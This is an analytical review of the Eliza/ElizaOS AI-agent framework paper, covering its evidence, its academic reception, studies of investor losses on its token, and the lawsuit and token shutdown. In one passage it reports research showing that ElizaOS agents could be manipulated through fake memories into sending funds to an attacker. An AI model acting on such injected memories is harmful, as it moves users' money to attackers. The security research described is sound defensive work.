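The stars and copies of Eliza's repository were better evidence of interest at the time because they were about Eliza itself, although copying a repository doesn't mean running an agent. The most useful figures would have been how many agents were active each week and how many transactions they made.

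### The evidence for stable performance

In the abstract, Walters and colleagues promise to show how Eliza achieves "stable performance". They then describe the runtime and its components, but give no response times, crash rates or results from repeating the same task. A sensible design can make software more stable, but they would need measurements like these to show that Eliza's did.

GAIA could have supplied some of this evidence. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a web page on testing agents with GAIA, lists several aspects of reliability beyond the number of correct answers, including whether an agent gives the same answer when it repeats a task and whether it copes with small changes in the task's format. Zhuge and colleagues had already reported the spread of GPTSwarm's scores over five runs and its time per question at Level 1, which was about 415 seconds with seven agents and 71 with one.

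For an agent that trades, consistency matters at least as much as average performance. If an agent handles each swap correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of completing twenty swaps without a mistake.

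## How industry and researchers received the paper

The crypto news site Cointelegraph covered the paper in January 2025, presenting Walters and colleagues' vision and their chart comparing Eliza with its rivals. It also reported that a community dashboard showed just over a dozen agents running on Eliza, a figure the paper leaves out. The dashboard may have missed many agents, since anyone can run the software privately, but the count is very small compared with the repository's 11,087 stars or the $20 billion attributed to Eliza's partners.

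The paper itself seems to have received little other coverage. Trade reporters were more interested in the AI16Z token and the fund behind it. Developers seem to have left few public comments on the paper, which they needed less because they could try the code. It was more useful to academics, who wanted a document to cite when they wrote about Eliza.

### Academic citations

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains that focuses on security and privacy, draws on the Eliza paper in detail. It classifies agents by what the user gives them. Conversational agents answer questions, such as how much ether a wallet holds. Instruction-following agents turn commands, such as a swap, into transactions. Goal-directed agents take an aim, such as higher returns at low risk, and work out their own steps over days or weeks.

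The survey also proposes a four-layer reference architecture, a general plan for building such agents. The application layer takes the user's request, the agent layer interprets it and makes a plan, the blockchain interaction layer turns the plan into transactions, and the blockchain executes them. Romandini and colleagues based the agent layer on several designs, including Eliza.

Romandini and colleagues are too generous about the trust scores, though. They describe the scores as a safeguard that blocks transactions "below configurable trust thresholds", but the Eliza paper gives neither the formula nor the threshold, so a reader can't tell from it how well the safeguard works. They also credit Eliza with letting developers define custom workflows, although Walters and colleagues list the lack of a workflow system among its limitations.

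The survey's table of example systems is more cautious. It lists Eliza as an instruction-following agent for analysing and using blockchain data, and its language model as "N/A". The goal-directed trading agents in the same table include those Minarsch and colleagues built on Fetch.ai's framework in 2020 and 2021. The survey therefore ranks this older project, which weakens Eliza's claim to be first, above Eliza for autonomy.

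According to the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the reference architecture is limited because it describes how developers build agent systems but not what trust guarantees each layer provides. The Eliza paper has the same limitation.

Other researchers cite Eliza more briefly. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) is about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage shared funds through votes by token holders. It cites the Eliza paper and two other works for the idea that agents can help manage a treasury efficiently, and gives ElizaOS as an example of agents that execute trades automatically. The Eliza paper has no results from managing a treasury, so it can support the claim that someone designed software for this purpose, but not that the software does it well.

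Agents that help run an organisation were still rare well after the paper appeared. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with data up to 1 September 2026) classified 855 crypto projects with AI agents. Only ten, including ai16z, described agents as participants in governance. These were the projects' own descriptions, so the true number could be smaller.

Shen and colleagues also mention a link between Eliza and Phala Network, which offers trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program ran inside them. An Eliza agent running in one could show that its own code, not a person, produced a transaction. This is useful for an agent that manages other people's money, but Shen and colleagues don't measure how many Eliza agents run this way.

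*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats easy deployment as part of the problem. It uses ElizaOS to show how little work it now takes to launch an agent with access to cryptocurrency, and cites the project's own web pages. Its example is a "Token Launcher" agent, which the project advertised as able to issue meme tokens, manage the market for them and run viral campaigns. The Eliza paper promotes "effortless" deployment as a benefit, but easy deployment also helps people who launch worthless tokens.

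None of these works appears to have tested the paper's claims about ease of use or performance. Patlan and colleagues, a Princeton-led team of security researchers, did run experiments on the software. They showed in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) that ElizaOS agents could be manipulated into sending funds to an attacker, even though the software kept wallet keys away from the model.

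### Did the agents make money for investors?

Trading is the first use that Walters and colleagues discuss, and ai16z promised investors a fund run by an AI agent. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) study how such projects turned out. They cite the Eliza paper for the framework's architecture and examine the wallets of agents built on it.

All three have ties to the crypto industry. Jay Yu and Danning Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Yu is also at Stanford. Amy Zhao is at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain, and at IC3, an academic research group on blockchains. Their employers benefit when the crypto industry does well, which makes the losses they report more credible. Their interpretation is mild given those losses. They write that the payoffs resemble those in studies of Ponzi and pyramid schemes, but they accuse nobody and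 attribute the results to an immature market.

#### Sample and method

Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 AI-related crypto projects with traded tokens and 182 that had raised venture capital. They removed those that weren't about investment on blockchains, which left 1,035. They then picked ten well-known projects with different strategies, without claiming that the ten are representative. Only three of the ten, including ai16z/Eliza, actively traded pooled money. The others gave advice, simulated trades or used passive strategies such as lending.

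They then measured profits and losses for a separate group of eleven projects on Solana, whose treasury wallets are public. Seven of these used ElizaOS. The study covers October 2024 to November 2025, with a final check of token holders' results at the end of February 2026.

For each wallet, they added the profit on tokens already sold to the gain or loss on tokens still held. They assumed that each wallet sold its tokens in the order it bought them. Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $2, then sells 150 at $1.50. The first 100 make a profit of $50 and the next 50 make a loss of $25, so the wallet has made $25 on its sales. If the price then falls to 10 cents, the 50 tokens it still holds, which cost $100, are worth $5. The wallet then has a paper loss of $95 and an overall loss of $70.

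The data consist of each wallet's balance at the end of each day, not its individual trades. A gift of tokens therefore looks like a purchase at that day's price, and a transfer to the owner's other wallet looks like a sale.

#### Results for token holders

Holders of the eleven tokens were down $191.7 million in total. The table below shows the approximate total for each project, calculated from its average result and number of wallets.

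| Project | Wallets | Share that lost money | Median result | Combined result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ai16z/Eliza | 323,320 | 66.6% | −$3.93 | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | 53.8% | −$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 65.8% | −$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 78.1% | −$29.69 | about −$166 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | 37.2% to 83.7% | −$21.05 to $0.00 | about −$54 million |

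Most of the combined loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which has about 1% of the wallets. It used ElizaOS but was a separate project from ai16z.

Two thirds of the ai16z/Eliza wallets lost money, about a quarter made a profit, and the rest broke exactly even. The median loss was $3.93, but the published summary doesn't give the typical stake, so it's unclear what share of an investment this was.

The holders' gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the token mainly moved money from some holders to others. The 844 most successful wallets, 1% of those that made a profit, took 83.6% of the profits. One wallet made $158.2 million, and another lost $75.5 million.

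Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that the median result was below zero on every platform, but in their table two of the eleven platforms have a median of exactly zero. They also give two different figures for the combined paper gains at their peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. Neither inconsistency changes the finding that most ai16z/Eliza wallets lost money.

Solana's own currency fell 54% from its peak to its low in this period, while the agent tokens fell 93% on average from their highs. A weak market therefore explains some of the agent tokens' losses, but probably not all of them.

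#### Results for the treasury

The ai16z treasury stayed in profit, and the eleven treasuries together were up $34.3 million. But on 30 November 2025 the ai16z treasury held $138,957, down from a peak of almost $23 million. It could be nearly empty and still show a profit because the profit figure includes gains on tokens that have since left the wallet. The method counts every departure as a sale, though some of those tokens may have gone to pay bills or into other wallets.

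The treasury held other projects' tokens, while investors held AI16Z, whose price depended on demand for it, so the treasury's profits did little for them. At its peak, AI16Z had a market value of about $2.7 billion, roughly 118 times the treasury's peak assets. If the fund had doubled its money at that point, the gain would have equaled less than 1% of the token's market value.

#### Who was trading?

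Yu and colleagues couldn't verify that the agents made their own trades. A blockchain records which wallet sent a transaction, but not whether an agent or a person signed it. The framework's code is public, but trading is an optional plugin and each agent's choice of plugins can stay private, so an outsider can't be sure that a given Eliza agent is able to trade. Yu and colleagues suggest remedies including trusted execution environments, such as Phala's.

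They also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol. The Eliza team said they originally aimed to combine social media sentiment, blockchain data and private information into trading signals, mostly for small meme tokens, but that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Their longer-term plan was a "trust marketplace", where people supply tips and agents turn them into recommendations. The trust score in the paper fits this plan because it depends partly on who recommended a token.

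This is a surprising admission from the makers of a framework known for trading agents, and it agrees with other evidence from the time. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which most agents failed to beat simply holding a set of large American stocks for four months. In another benchmark they cite, the design of the agent system affected profits more than the choice of model did, so a good framework might still help. Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may trade better.

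The study measures tokens and treasuries, not the quality of the software. Well-made software can correctly execute a bad trade, and a token can collapse while its developers are improving the code.

### The lawsuit and the end of the token

The company behind Eliza ran into financial trouble before any lawsuit. According to a project update of 12 April 2026, Walters was shutting down Eliza Labs because the market had worsened, the treasury was running out and the company had missed its revenue targets (ElizaOS, 2026). He promised to continue Eliza as an open-source community project, and one long-standing contributor offered to keep working on it in a personal capacity.

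Eight days later, an investor filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York against defendants including Eliza Labs, Walters and the ai16z organisation. According to Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the investor alleged that the project had borrowed credibility from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, by imitating its name. The firm did object to the name, and the project rebranded as ElizaOS in January 2025, the same month the paper appeared.

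The complaint also alleged that people operated the supposedly autonomous agent, which matters more for the paper's subject. It relied partly on an October 2024 report by Protos, a crypto news site. If the allegation is true, investors put money into a supposedly AI-run fund that people actually ran. The wallet records that Yu and colleagues studied can't show whether it is true.

Claim Depot's summary of the complaint doesn't mention the Eliza paper, but it does mention the documentation and the code repositories with their hundreds of contributors, which the investor called part of a facade of legitimacy. That goes too far as a description of the code, because outsiders used the software and researchers ran experiments on it. But real software can still help to sell a token on false promises, so the code's existence doesn't refute the complaint.

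The investor also objected to how the project replaced AI16Z with a new token, ELIZAOS, in October and November 2025. The total supply rose from 1.1 billion to 11 billion tokens, and existing holders allegedly received only 60% of the new supply. Someone who had owned 1% of the old tokens would then own 0.6% of the new ones.

This exchange could also affect the results of Yu and colleagues, because under their method a wallet that handed in its old tokens would appear to have sold them. Unless they also tracked the new token, they would have missed any losses on it after the exchange.

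The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses, a small fraction of the roughly 215,000 implied by the study, though the two counts cover different periods.

The case ended in a settlement. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (5 August 2026) reported a post on X in which Walters said the team had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds. He called the claim "ridiculous" and said they couldn't afford to fight it. The settlement did not resolve the allegation about human operators.

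Walters wrote, "The token is dead. Completely." The foundation that had supported it was winding down, and there would be no buybacks or other measures to raise the price. He said he owned the intellectual property, was starting over, and would never again let a token "come close to Eliza".

Projects in this industry often keep updating their code after their token fails. Of the 364 projects that Shen and colleagues found with both a token and public code, 107 had updated their code within the previous 180 days but had a token with a total market value of no more than $1 million. The researchers also found that developers of agent-building tools mostly worked in public repositories and didn't finance themselves through a token. Walters now plans to work the same way, and told his followers that the project would still be around in ten years.
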